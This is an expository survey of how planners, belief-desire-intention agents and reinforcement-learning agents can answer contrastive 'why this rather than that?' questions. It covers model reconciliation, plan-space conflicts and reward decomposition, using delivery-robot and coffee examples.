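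The researchers had also guessed that each explanation would cite a single abstraction, but only 71 of the 151 did, and the other 80 cited between two and five. One likely reason is that people describe a chain of causes. For example, the truck has no refrigeration, so the meat would spoil after 21 minutes, so the driver has to visit the butcher first. Removing either of the first two links would eliminate the alternative's disadvantage, so a program that looks for the smallest sufficient set would name only one of them and leave the listener to supply the rest. The study tested only what people write, and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be satisfied with similar explanations from a program.

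### What every plan with B must give up

In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) also object to comparing two plans, but on the grounds that the plans may differ in ways unrelated to the foil. They look instead for what is true of every plan that contains the foil. For the delivery robot, every plan that uses the bridge has to leave the other cargo behind. This would still be true if the planner had overlooked a quicker place to unload, but the figure of 11 minutes would be wrong.

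They define a plan property as anything that is either true or false of a plan. Property $p$ entails property $q$ if every plan with $p$ also has $q$. They apply these definitions to tasks in which the budget is too small to achieve all the goals. In their example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. If the user asks why the plan doesn't deliver the first package, the answer is that the truck would then be unable to deliver one of the other two. With 16 units of fuel, this conflict disappears.

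The program finds these conflicts by looking for minimal unsolvable sets of goals. The goals in such a set can't all be achieved together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The search can start with all the goals and remove them one at a time, calling the planner each time to test whether the remaining goals are achievable. In the worst case, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of goals. A specific question makes the search easier because it fixes some of the goals from the start.

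The same approach can handle preferences about how the work is done. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) built a web tool and tried it on a delivery task with 11 properties, such as which packages share a truck and which road the red truck avoids. The properties had ten minimal conflicts. A user might ask why the plan doesn't avoid the road between the café and the packing station, and learn that if it did, packages 0 and 2 couldn't travel in the same truck. Eifler and Hoffmann call the results of a pilot study encouraging, but all six participants were planning researchers from their own group.

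These answers suit someone who is still deciding what they want, because they show what each preference would require giving up. But someone must list the relevant properties beforehand, and the answers don't show what causes a conflict. The user in the fuel example learns that the three deliveries are incompatible, but not that three more units of fuel would make them all possible. Loosening the fuel limit would show that.

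### The smallest change that would make B best

For routes on a map, there is a more direct way to find what stands in B's way. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, let the user draw the route they expected, and then calculate the smallest change to the map that would make it the best one. This reverses the usual problem, in which the map is fixed and the program looks for the route. If $w$ lists the cost of each stretch of the map and $w'$ the altered costs, the basic form is

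$$\min_{w'} \sum_j |w'_j - w_j| \quad \text{such that B is a cheapest route under } w'$$

In their version, each patch of ground is either easy to cross (1 unit per metre) or hard (8 units), and the program minimises the number of patches that change type. Their faster method works in rounds:

1. Find the best route on the current map and add it to a list of rivals.
2. Find the fewest changes to the original map that make B at least as good as every rival on the list.
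3. Find the best route on the changed map. If it is B, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the changed map.

On a map of a university campus, this took 0.4 to 1.6 seconds for each of ten questions. A general search through possible map changes was slightly faster for the two simplest questions, but took 49 minutes for one that needed 14 changes and more than an hour for the three that needed more.

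Unlike loosening, this method can also make A worse. For the delivery robot, the bridge would tie with the road if unloading took two minutes less, if the road took two minutes longer, or if each changed by one minute. The formula ranks these three changes equally because they are the same size. Loosening allows only the first, because a slower road would rule out the original nine-minute plan. Ties were common on the campus map too, where one question had 22 equally small answers, each changing 37 patches.

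Brandão and colleagues tested their answers on 19 people with experience of planning algorithms. Participants guessed which of two routes was faster, then saw the correct answer with an explanation, and repeated this for several pairs of routes. The median participant guessed correctly 80% of the time when the explanations showed one smallest map change, and about 65% of the time both when they gave only the two travel times and when they showed every equally small change (up to 27). Only 12 or 13 people saw each type of explanation, so these differences are at most suggestive, but they fit the idea that people learn more about a map from causes than from travel times.

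Alsheeb and Brandão (2023), in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, applied the method to central London, using real data on closures, one-way streets, congestion and speed limits. One answer was that the user's route wasn't the fastest because Endell Street was closed and Long Acre was one-way. They also handled questions such as "Why not go through this point?", which don't specify the rest of the route. In one example, the answer had 11 changes when they used the shortest route through the point, but 4 when they tried many routes.

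One reason in that shorter answer was that the Strand, a major road, "is not closed to traffic". Closing it would help make the user's route the best one. But few people would accept an open road as a reason, so the smallest change to a map isn't always a good explanation.

### When no plan contains B

Sometimes the foil is impossible rather than just worse. Krarup and colleagues treat a missing plan as one with a very high cost, so they can use the same search for causes. In one of their tasks, a satellite has to take both infrared and visible-light images, and the user rules out the only instrument that can take visible-light images. The task becomes possible again if the program drops the condition that an instrument must support the type of image it takes.

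Equal cost is a questionable target here. One foil in their study required a large, unrefrigerated truck. The truck was too heavy for the bridge, and the meat would spoil on the long way round. People most often cited the truck's weight, but the researchers scored this as only a partial cause because, without the weight limit, the truck could cross in time to save the meat but its route would still be slower than the original. Yet the weight limit is a complete answer for someone who asks why the task is impossible.

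Chakraborti and colleagues describe three other ways to explain why a task has no solution. The first, an "excuse", is a change to the starting facts that would make the task possible, such as having somewhere to unload beside the bridge. The second is to simplify the task as far as possible while keeping it impossible, so the person has less to think about. The program can then identify an intermediate step that any plan would need but none can reach, such as the robot becoming light enough to cross. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) extends this approach to foils that users state as constraints on the plan. The third is a formal certificate that the goal cannot be reached. This is the firmest proof, but it can be so complicated that it is useful mainly to developers.

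If the user's own demands make the alternative impossible, conflicts between plan properties can explain why. The tool by Eifler and Hoffmann shows every minimal set of demands that can't be met together. They suggest focusing on the sets that include a demand the user has just added, so that the user can see which other demands it conflicts with.

All of these explanations assume that the task is impossible. If the planner only ran out of time, loosening a condition might just make the search easier, and the program would wrongly report that condition as the obstacle. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats limits of the task and limits of the search as separate explanations. When a simulated robot couldn't find a way to grasp a tap, the program reported that it would succeed without a limit on movement between steps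 and with the target 0.15 metres from its original position. When a user's suggested movement would have caused a collision, the program found a similar movement that was possible and asked whether the user meant that one. In a third case, a user asked why the robot's arm didn't pass to the left of a table to reach a shelf. The planner had been limited to 10 seconds, so the program ran it for longer until it found such a movement, and reported that 30 seconds would have been enough.

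## What if the person asking has a different picture of the task?

The explanations so far have used the planner's own description of the task. They work for someone who shares that description, but people often expect B because they have a fact wrong. Someone who doesn't know about the bridge's weight limit thinks the bridge takes 4 minutes, so the answer "the bridge would take 11 minutes" will only puzzle them.

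Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called explanations that use only the planner's model a "soliloquy". They proposed comparing the agent's planning model with the one the person believes the agent has. In this approach, which they call model reconciliation, an explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the agent's plan optimal in it.

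Someone who expects the delivery robot to make a 4-minute trip over the bridge only needs to learn about the weight limit. They can then work out that the robot would have to unload first, which makes the 9-minute road best. If they also believe that unloading takes only 2 minutes, the bridge still looks better at 6 minutes, so they need the correct unloading time too. Someone who already knows about the weight limit but has the unloading time wrong needs only the correct time.

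Model reconciliation gives the weight limit as the answer because that is the fact the person doesn't know. Unlike loosening the task, it doesn't penalise the weight limit for how much better the bridge would be without it.

### What counts as an explanation

Let $M^R$ be the robot's model and $M^H$ the person's. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in $M$. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest in its own model, but it needs explaining when $C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$. A set of corrections turns $M^H$ into a new model $\hat{M}$, and the explanation is complete if

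$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

The corrections can concern the starting state, the goal, or an action's conditions, effects or cost. Each correction has to agree with the robot's model, which rules out made-up obstacles. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule a planner could deceive people with false explanations.

Their main example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person thinks that the robot can move in any posture and that lowering the torso always takes a separate action, crouching. The two models therefore differ on three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking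 lowers the torso. The table shows what the person would expect after learning some of these facts, if the best plan is the one with the fewest actions.

| What the person has learned | Cheapest plan in their model | Does the robot's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Pick up, move, put down | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | No |
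| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Yes, in a tie |
| All three facts | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |

The simplest way to give a complete explanation is to list every difference between the robot's model and the person's, but for a large model that list could be very long and mostly irrelevant. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the robot's plan look best to the person. In this example, it is the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm.

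A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later read that moving requires a lowered torso, they will think the plan is faulty because the robot should also have crouched. A monotonic explanation prevents this because the plan must remain optimal whatever further corrections the person receives. The shortest monotonic explanation for Fetch is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it.

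Even a monotonic explanation can leave a contrastive question open, because a plan that ties with another still counts as optimal. After this explanation, the person would think that crouching works just as well as tucking. If they had asked "Why did it tuck its arm rather than just crouch?", the explanation would omit the one fact they need.

### Finding the corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program treats each model as a list of facts and searches through the possible lists:

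1. Start with the person's model.
2. Change one fact to match the robot's model.
3. Run a planner on the result to check whether the robot's plan is now the cheapest.
4. If no single correction works, try pairs, then sets of three, and so on.

When sets of corrections are the same size, the program first tries those that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect.

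To find a monotonic explanation, the program searches in the other direction, starting with the robot's model and putting the person's mistakes back in. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that don't make the plan look wrong in any combination. The robot then has to correct only the remaining mistakes. If one set of mistakes makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip all larger sets that contain it.

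Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, creating the "human" models by randomly deleting conditions and effects of actions. In four block-stacking problems, the models differed on ten facts. The minimally complete explanations had two or three corrections, and the monotonic ones had three to five. For a planetary rover, also with ten differences, both kinds had one or two. In delivery problems with five differences, both kinds had four or five, so they were hardly shorter than the full list of differences.

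The search can be very slow, because ten differences allow 1,024 possible models and checking each one means solving a planning problem. For one block-stacking problem, finding the minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences but nearly two hours with ten. Another version of the search replaces the check that the plan is optimal with quicker tests, such as whether every action in the plan serves some purpose. In two of the delivery problems, this version stopped after three corrections when five were necessary, so the person's model would still have allowed a better plan.

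### Where B comes in

The basic method answers "why this plan?" by defending the plan against every alternative in the person's model, so the answer may include facts unrelated to B. Suppose the person also believes that a ferry could take the robot across in 6 minutes, but the ferry isn't running. A complete explanation has to mention both the weight limit and the ferry. If the person asked only "Why not the bridge?", the weight limit is enough.

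Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about their group's research, write this as a weaker condition. If $\hat{\Pi}$ is the set of foils, such as all plans that cross the bridge, the program looks for the fewest corrections for which

$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) \le C(\pi', \hat{M}) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \in \hat{\Pi}$$

Answering a stated foil never takes more corrections than the default, because the plan has to match fewer alternatives. But the person may still think the ferry is best and have to ask again, so the explanation can take several exchanges.

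### Do people explain and judge plans this way?

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot works inside a damaged building while a human commander outside has an old map. Rubble has blocked some of the paths on the map, and other paths have opened up.

In the first study, 22 participants played the robot, and each explained 12 plans by marking changes on a teammate's map. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that the plan would work and was the best, and they mostly gave the full list of differences. The other ten had the same task but were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

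These results show that people can find minimally complete explanations, but not that they prefer them, since the second group's instructions nearly defined such an explanation. The participants were also more convinced that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many wrote comments, and some compared the plan's cost with the costs of particular alternatives, much as a planner does when it is forced to include the foil in a new plan.

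In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and gave up 5 for an explanation. The explanation was randomly chosen to be the full list of differences, a minimally complete list, or a list of only the differences that concerned actions in the plan. On some maps, the last kind showed that the plan worked but not that it was the best.

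Chakraborti and colleagues report that most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, and that most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But no comparison group judged the same plans without explanations. When the robot's best plan came with a complete explanation, "best possible" was always the right answer, so anyone who just trusted the robot would also have done well. The maps where the explanation showed only that the plan worked provide better evidence, because participants usually recognised this too.

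The setting also favoured the method. The two models differed only in a map, which people can take in at a glance, and the researchers knew exactly what the participants believed because they had supplied the old map.

### What if the agent doesn't know what the person believes?

Outside an experiment, the agent rarely has a copy of the person's model. One remedy is to find an explanation that works for every model the person might have. In an example by Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, which leaves 16 possible models.

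Instead of checking all 16 models, the program builds two: the most permissive, in which every uncertain belief makes the task easier, and the strictest, in which every one makes it harder. If the robot's plan works in the strictest model, it works in all of them. If no plan has a lower cost in the most permissive model, none has a lower cost in any of the others. A set of corrections that meets both conditions is therefore enough for all 16.

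Such an explanation may include things the person already knows, so the robot can ask first. In another of the book's examples, it asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. She says yes, which means the plan already looks best to her and the robot doesn't need to explain anything more.

If the agent has no estimate of the person's beliefs, it can learn from other people's reactions. Sreedharan and colleagues describe training a program to predict whether a person will find each step of a plan puzzling after receiving certain facts. The agent then looks for the set of facts that takes the least effort to convey and after which no step should seem puzzling. This avoids describing the person's model, but the predictions are useful only if the people in the training data think like the person asking.

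The question itself is also evidence. Someone who asks "Why not the bridge?" probably thinks that the robot can cross it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use this kind of clue in a robot arm on a wheelchair, built for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", a language model picks out the object and the action and compares them with the robot's records. It checks:

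- whether the robot knows this kind of object
- whether the action is in fact available, in which case there is no real disagreement
- whether the robot has located such an object in the room
- whether an unmet condition is blocking the action, or the robot has never learned it

The first check that reveals a mismatch supplies the explanation. For example, the robot may be unable to pour into a mug because, according to its records, it isn't holding the thermos flask.

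Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or constructed situations, running each three times. It was right every time about objects missing from the robot's picture of the room, and 79% of the time about unmet conditions. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a short dictionary of these names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92%. One of the researchers and the same language model scored the answers, and no users took part. The system answers only "why can't you?" questions, so it doesn't have to show that one plan is better than another.

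Sometimes the agent is the one with the false belief. The original method treats the agent's model as correct, so it would "correct" a person who was right. In the system by Besch and colleagues, the user can object, "But the microwave is open!", and the program then changes the robot's record. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a logical account of this case, in which the user's knowledge stands for the truth and the user supplies the facts or actions the agent is missing.

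### What if nobody can find the cheapest plan?

The formal condition assumes that people with the right facts can work out which plan is best. In the delivery example, this takes only one addition and a comparison, but real plans can be far too complicated for people to compare. In the search-and-rescue study, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route.

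Sreedharan and colleagues accept that people aren't perfectly rational, but reply that the explanations still helped in user studies. They also suggest reducing the person's work by simplifying the task, answering a stated foil, or showing an example of a costlier plan that contains B. The last suggestion fits the delivery robot. The correction "the bridge has a weight limit" gives the reason, and the 11-minute hypothetical plan saves the person from working out the consequences. According to the book, though, researchers are still far from an accurate model of human reasoning, so an agent can't reliably predict how much help a person needs.

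Computers can't always find an optimal plan either. Sarwar notes that no method can do this in every case for hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuous change. He therefore uses model reconciliation to explain why no plan exists when the person thinks one does, which doesn't require finding an optimal plan.

In his example, a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a certain cell on a grid. It starts with 10 units of charge and normally uses 2 per cell, but 4 where oil has spilled. The person doesn't know about the oil or about some of the obstacles. Sarwar's program goes through the routes that the person might expect:

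1. Take a route from the person's map, ignoring the battery.
2. Check it against the robot's map. If an obstacle blocks it, report the obstacle and go on to another route.
3. Otherwise, check the battery using the person's own figures. If the charge runs out, discard the route, because it fails in both models.
4. If the route still seems possible, check the battery using the robot's figures. The charge must run out somewhere, so find a smallest set of conflicting constraints and report the stretch of the route that it comes from.

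Each route the person expects thus serves as a foil, and the program only has to show that the route fails. Explaining one failure took about 0.2 seconds on average, but going through all the routes took about 23 minutes. As with his reachability analysis, the result holds only for plans up to a fixed length.

### Acting as people expect

An agent can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the person, an approach researchers call explicable planning. The agent looks for a plan that works in its own model of the task and is as close as possible to optimal in the person's.

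In the search-and-rescue study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that matched the commander's map needed no corrections but cost 16, nearly three times as much. A compromise cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan matched their map. They asked about the compromise roughly as often as about the robot's best plan, presumably because both looked wrong without the missing facts.

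Sometimes the agent can't do what the person expects. Someone who doesn't know about the bridge's weight limit would expect the delivery robot to drive straight across, but the robot could cross only if it stopped and unloaded its cargo first, and the person would then want to know why it had unloaded.

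## How do agents built from goals and rules answer?

A planner works out a new plan for each task. Many robots and control programs instead choose from a library of short plans that programmers wrote in advance. The best-known design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the facts it has stored about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. One practical reason for this design, according to *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), is that searching for a plan from scratch may take too long for a system that has to react quickly.

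Each plan in the library has a trigger (such as a new goal), a condition that must hold before the agent may use the plan, and a list of steps. Suppose the delivery robot has two plans for delivering a parcel, one that uses the bridge and requires the robot to be light, and one that uses the road and has no condition. A heavily loaded robot takes the road. The answer to "Why not the bridge?" is that the bridge plan's condition failed because the robot wasn't light, and finding this answer takes no new planning.

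But this robot can't report that unloading and then crossing would take 11 minutes. A planner can combine those two steps by itself, whereas a BDI agent considers the combination only if a programmer has written a plan that includes both.

### The coffee example

Researchers often describe a plan library as a goal-plan tree. Below each goal are the plans that could achieve it, and below each plan are its steps, which may be actions or smaller goals. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee and has three options:

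- **Kitchen coffee** (free but poor), if a staff card is available. The agent gets a card, either its own or a colleague's, then goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.
- **Office coffee** (free and decent), if a colleague called Ann is in her office. The agent goes there, takes a coffee pod and gets the coffee.
- **Shop coffee** (good but expensive), if the agent has money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

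Winikoff's algorithm explains an action using three kinds of reason, which the psychologist Bertram Malle found that people use to explain their own actions:

1. **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. The algorithm leaves out goals that merely offer a choice, because "get kitchen coffee" is more informative than "get coffee".
2. **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, together with the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
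3. **Preferences** (Winikoff calls them "valuings") cover the options that were available but that the agent didn't take.

Suppose the agent gets its own card and then has coffee in the kitchen. Ann is out, the agent has money, and it could also have used a colleague's card. The table below lists six reasons that answer the question "Why did you get your own card?"

The algorithm uses the foil, B, to shorten this list. It finds the point in the tree where the branches leading to A and B split. It keeps the choice made at that point but removes the goals, conditions and choices above it, because A and B share them. It also removes the conditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they found them surprising.

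| Reason for getting its own card | Kind | "Rather than a colleague's card?" | "Rather than going to the shop?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | Removed | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Belief | Removed | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | Removed | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | Removed | Kept |
| It had its own card | Belief | Kept | Kept |
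| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Preference | Kept | Kept |

Winikoff works through the question about a colleague's card, for which the filter leaves two reasons. The last column comes from applying the same formulas to the shop. For the shop, the branches split at the top of the tree, so the filter removes nothing. The answer still mentions Ann's absence and the choice between cards, although neither is relevant to the shop. The filter therefore works well when A and B are close together in the tree, but less well when they are far apart.

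### When the person doesn't state a foil

If the person asks only "Why A?", the algorithm works out the answer for every valid foil and combines them:

$$\mathcal{E}_{A/?} = \bigcup_{F \in \text{vf}(A)} \mathcal{E}_{A/F}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{A/F}$ is the set of reasons for doing A rather than F, and $\text{vf}(A)$ is the set of valid foils. A reason stays in the answer if it matters for at least one valid foil.

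A valid foil is something the agent could have done instead of A. To avoid exploring every possible course of events, Winikoff checks only that A and the foil belong to different options of the same choice and that each could be the first action of its option. If A is getting its own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answers for these three foils together include all six reasons, so in this example the algorithm leaves out no reasons unless the person names the foil.

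By the same test, going to the kitchen has no valid foil, because the agent had already chosen kitchen coffee when it went to get the card. Someone who first noticed the agent on its way to the kitchen would have to mention the shop in their question.

The algorithm can also assume the wrong foil. In another of Winikoff's examples, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full answer includes the fact that the first side was ready. The contrastive answer is just "because I have a spatula", since the algorithm assumes the question is why the robot didn't toss the pancake instead. This doesn't help someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment, and Winikoff suspects that this is why people in a later experiment preferred the full answer.

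### How much shorter are the answers?

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. Once the full answer had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed about the same, however long the full answer became. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full answers for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

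This is good evidence that naming a foil keeps answers manageable in large trees. But the test measured only the number of reasons, not whether they were relevant, and the conditions in the random trees had no meaning. A median can also hide cases like the shop, where the filter removes nothing.

### Did the agent really prefer A?

The beliefs in these answers are faithful because they come from conditions that the agent checked. The preferences are more doubtful because the algorithm, in its basic form, infers them from the agent's choice instead of looking them up. If an option was available and the agent didn't take it, the algorithm concludes that the agent preferred the option it took. An answer such as "It preferred its own card" may therefore only restate the choice.

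Davies and Esfandiari point out in *Ex-Plan* that when several plans are available, the software that runs the agent chooses between them, and it may go by their order or some other tie-breaking rule. If the agent used its own card because that plan came first in the file, citing a preference would be a rationalisation. Programmers can avoid this by marking the options as ordered, which Winikoff's trees allow, or by recording what counts for and against each one, such as its price.

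Davies and Esfandiari's own method looks for what blocked B, using the agent's plans and a log of its activity:

1. Find the plan that produced A.
2. Find the plans that contain B. If there are several, choose the one whose trigger and conditions are most like those of A's plan.
3. List the conditions that B's plan requires and A's plan doesn't.
4. For each of these conditions, find the last event in the log that made it false.

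In Davies and Esfandiari's example, a household robot orders beer online rather than getting one from the fridge. To get one from the fridge, the robot must believe there is beer in it, and the log shows that the robot dropped this belief when it got there and found none. Winikoff's algorithm would also give "no beer in the fridge" as the reason, but Davies and Esfandiari's method adds when and how the robot found out. They tested their method on three small programs, without users. If nothing blocked B, the method can't explain the choice unless the log records why the agent chose one plan over the other.

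A log covers only what has already happened. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a "dry run" for questions about what an agent can't do. In their example, an inspector asks a rover in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain point. Without moving, the agent tries to select the plan for going there and reports the rule that stops it, which is that the point is too close to a storage drum. The researchers had not yet built the system.

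### Which conditions are worth mentioning?

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people from universities to rate explanations of a kitchen robot's surprising actions. In one case, a user asks the robot to put cups in the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the cups but goes to the dishwasher first, because its door is closed and the robot can't open it while holding things. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations that gave the key conditions scored 4.38 on average, and those that gave many of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that gave only the overall goal scored 1.59, presumably because people already knew it.

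These ratings support removing shared goals, as Winikoff's filter does. Wang and colleagues' program finds the conditions behind an action by going up through the larger plans that contain the action. It then adds the steps up to the next action that changes one of those conditions, such as opening the dishwasher door.

Their program also explains some actions without being asked. For each action, it keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next, and it explains any next action that isn't on the list. It then adds that action to the list so that it doesn't explain the same thing every time.

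### Agents with policies and norms

Some rules state what an agent should do rather than when a plan will work. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses such rules to explain a program that schedules hospital nurses. Its 20 policies forbid understaffed shifts, call for consecutive days off and set out individual nurses' preferences. The program may break policies, but it looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. An understaffed shift adds 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, and any other violation adds 3.

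This program, which isn't a BDI agent, answers questions much as a planner does, by adding the foil as a constraint and solving the problem again. It then lists the policies that the new schedule breaks, rather than showing the user two schedules to compare. One question is why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday 3 February 2024 off. Making her work that day would incur a penalty of 3 for breaking the policy that her first weekly day off should be a Saturday, so the program gives that policy as the reason. This works because the original schedule breaks no policies, so any violation in the new one must come from the foil.

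The second example is less convincing. A user asks why a nurse, Howard, isn't on the day shift on 8 February. When the program puts him there, the search for the best schedule takes too long to finish, so the program stops once five seconds pass without a new schedule. In the last schedule it found, another nurse, Yanni, works nights instead of the day shift she prefers. The program answers that "all possible schedules would violate policies", but an unfinished search can't establish that. The program adds that other schedules may break different policies, but there could also be one that breaks none.

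Twelve people took part in a survey about these two answers. Nine said each answer made sense straight away, but five wanted more information about Howard.

BDI agents can also weigh whether to follow a rule. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues turn each norm into a small goal-plan tree with options to comply, knowingly violate the norm, or do nothing if it doesn't apply. In their example, train passengers must buy a ticket or risk a fine. A ticket costs 1 unit, and the expected cost of a fine is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values paying for public services. It buys the ticket if the factor is 0.5, but travels without one if the factor is 2, because the weighted price is then higher than the expected fine.

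Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues designed this system to make decisions rather than explain them, but it shows how an agent could explain what a preference is based on. If someone asks "Why did you travel without a ticket rather than buy one?", the agent could cite the two costs, 1.5 and 2. That explanation would be faithful because the agent compared those numbers when it chose.

### The reasons are only as good as the rules

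All of these answers depend on what someone wrote down. If a programmer enters the wrong weight limit for the bridge, "the robot was too heavy" is still a faithful account of why the robot took the road, but the decision was a mistake. The answer also doesn't explain why the limit is there. In the ticket example, someone chose 1.5 for the fine, and a different figure could have reversed the decision.

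How programmers write a condition also affects how much it explains. One of Davies and Esfandiari's test programs controls a car that turns left rather than right at a junction. The car turns right only if the stored route choice is "right", so citing that unmet condition almost repeats the question. The useful reason, a report of heavy traffic, appears earlier in the log.

Some reasons never appear in the program. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) notes that when an event rather than a goal triggers a plan, the plan's purpose may exist only in the designer's mind. A rule such as "when the battery is low, drive to the charger" works without any record of its purpose.

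Writing the rules also takes work. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) notes that programmers have to write plans by hand in AgentSpeak, a widely used language for BDI agents, and proposes generating them automatically from a formal statement of the goals. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) suggests that language models could write or adapt plans while the agent is running. It also describes NatBDI, a system in which developers write the plans in simple English. When none of those plans fits the situation, NatBDI chooses the action using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so there is no written condition to give as the reason.

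## How does an agent that scores its actions answer?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has only a Q-value, or score, for each action and no written rules to cite. Its simplest answer to "Why the road rather than the bridge?" is that the road scored −9 and the bridge −11.

That answer is faithful, but a single total doesn't show the reasons behind it. In the planning example, the bridge scored −11 because the robot had to unload first. If the bridge had no weight limit but the robot might get stuck on it, the scores could still be −9 and −11, for a different reason. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing game, where a high score for swerving doesn't show whether the car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

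The score for B also covers less than a planner's answer does. A planner works out the best plan that includes the bridge, whereas a Q-value assumes that the robot goes back to its usual policy after one action. If the robot chooses a new action every metre, "the bridge" means rolling one metre onto it, and the usual policy may then be to back off and take the road. B would score only slightly worse than A, and the score would contain no information about crossing. (In the examples below, crossing the bridge is a single action.)

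The usual policy may also be bad at whatever comes after B. If the robot has never learned to find its way around the far bank, the bridge will get a low score even though a better policy would do well there.

### Splitting the score into parts

In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward into parts that mean something to people, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part. Many rewards are already sums. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the computer game Dota 2 whose reward adds up more than ten quantities, such as net worth, kills and deaths. If $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$, then

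$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The delivery robot's scores might have three parts:

| Part | Road | Bridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −9 | −4 | −5 |
| Getting stuck | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Noise | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −9 | −11 | +2 |

The −6 comes from a 10% chance of losing 60 points. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. The bridge is 5 minutes faster, but it is slightly noisier, and the risk of getting stuck outweighs the time saved.

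The parts have to describe the same future, and an earlier training method failed to ensure this. It trained each part as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that part alone. The robot's time score would then assume fast routes from now on, while its score for getting stuck would assume safe ones, and no real trip might achieve both. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different procedure after each step:

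1. Add up the parts for every action available in the next state $s'$.
2. Find the action $a^+$ with the best total.
3. Update every part on the assumption that the agent will take $a^+$:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. If the agent stores a separate value for every state and action, each part provably converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof doesn't cover the version that uses neural networks.

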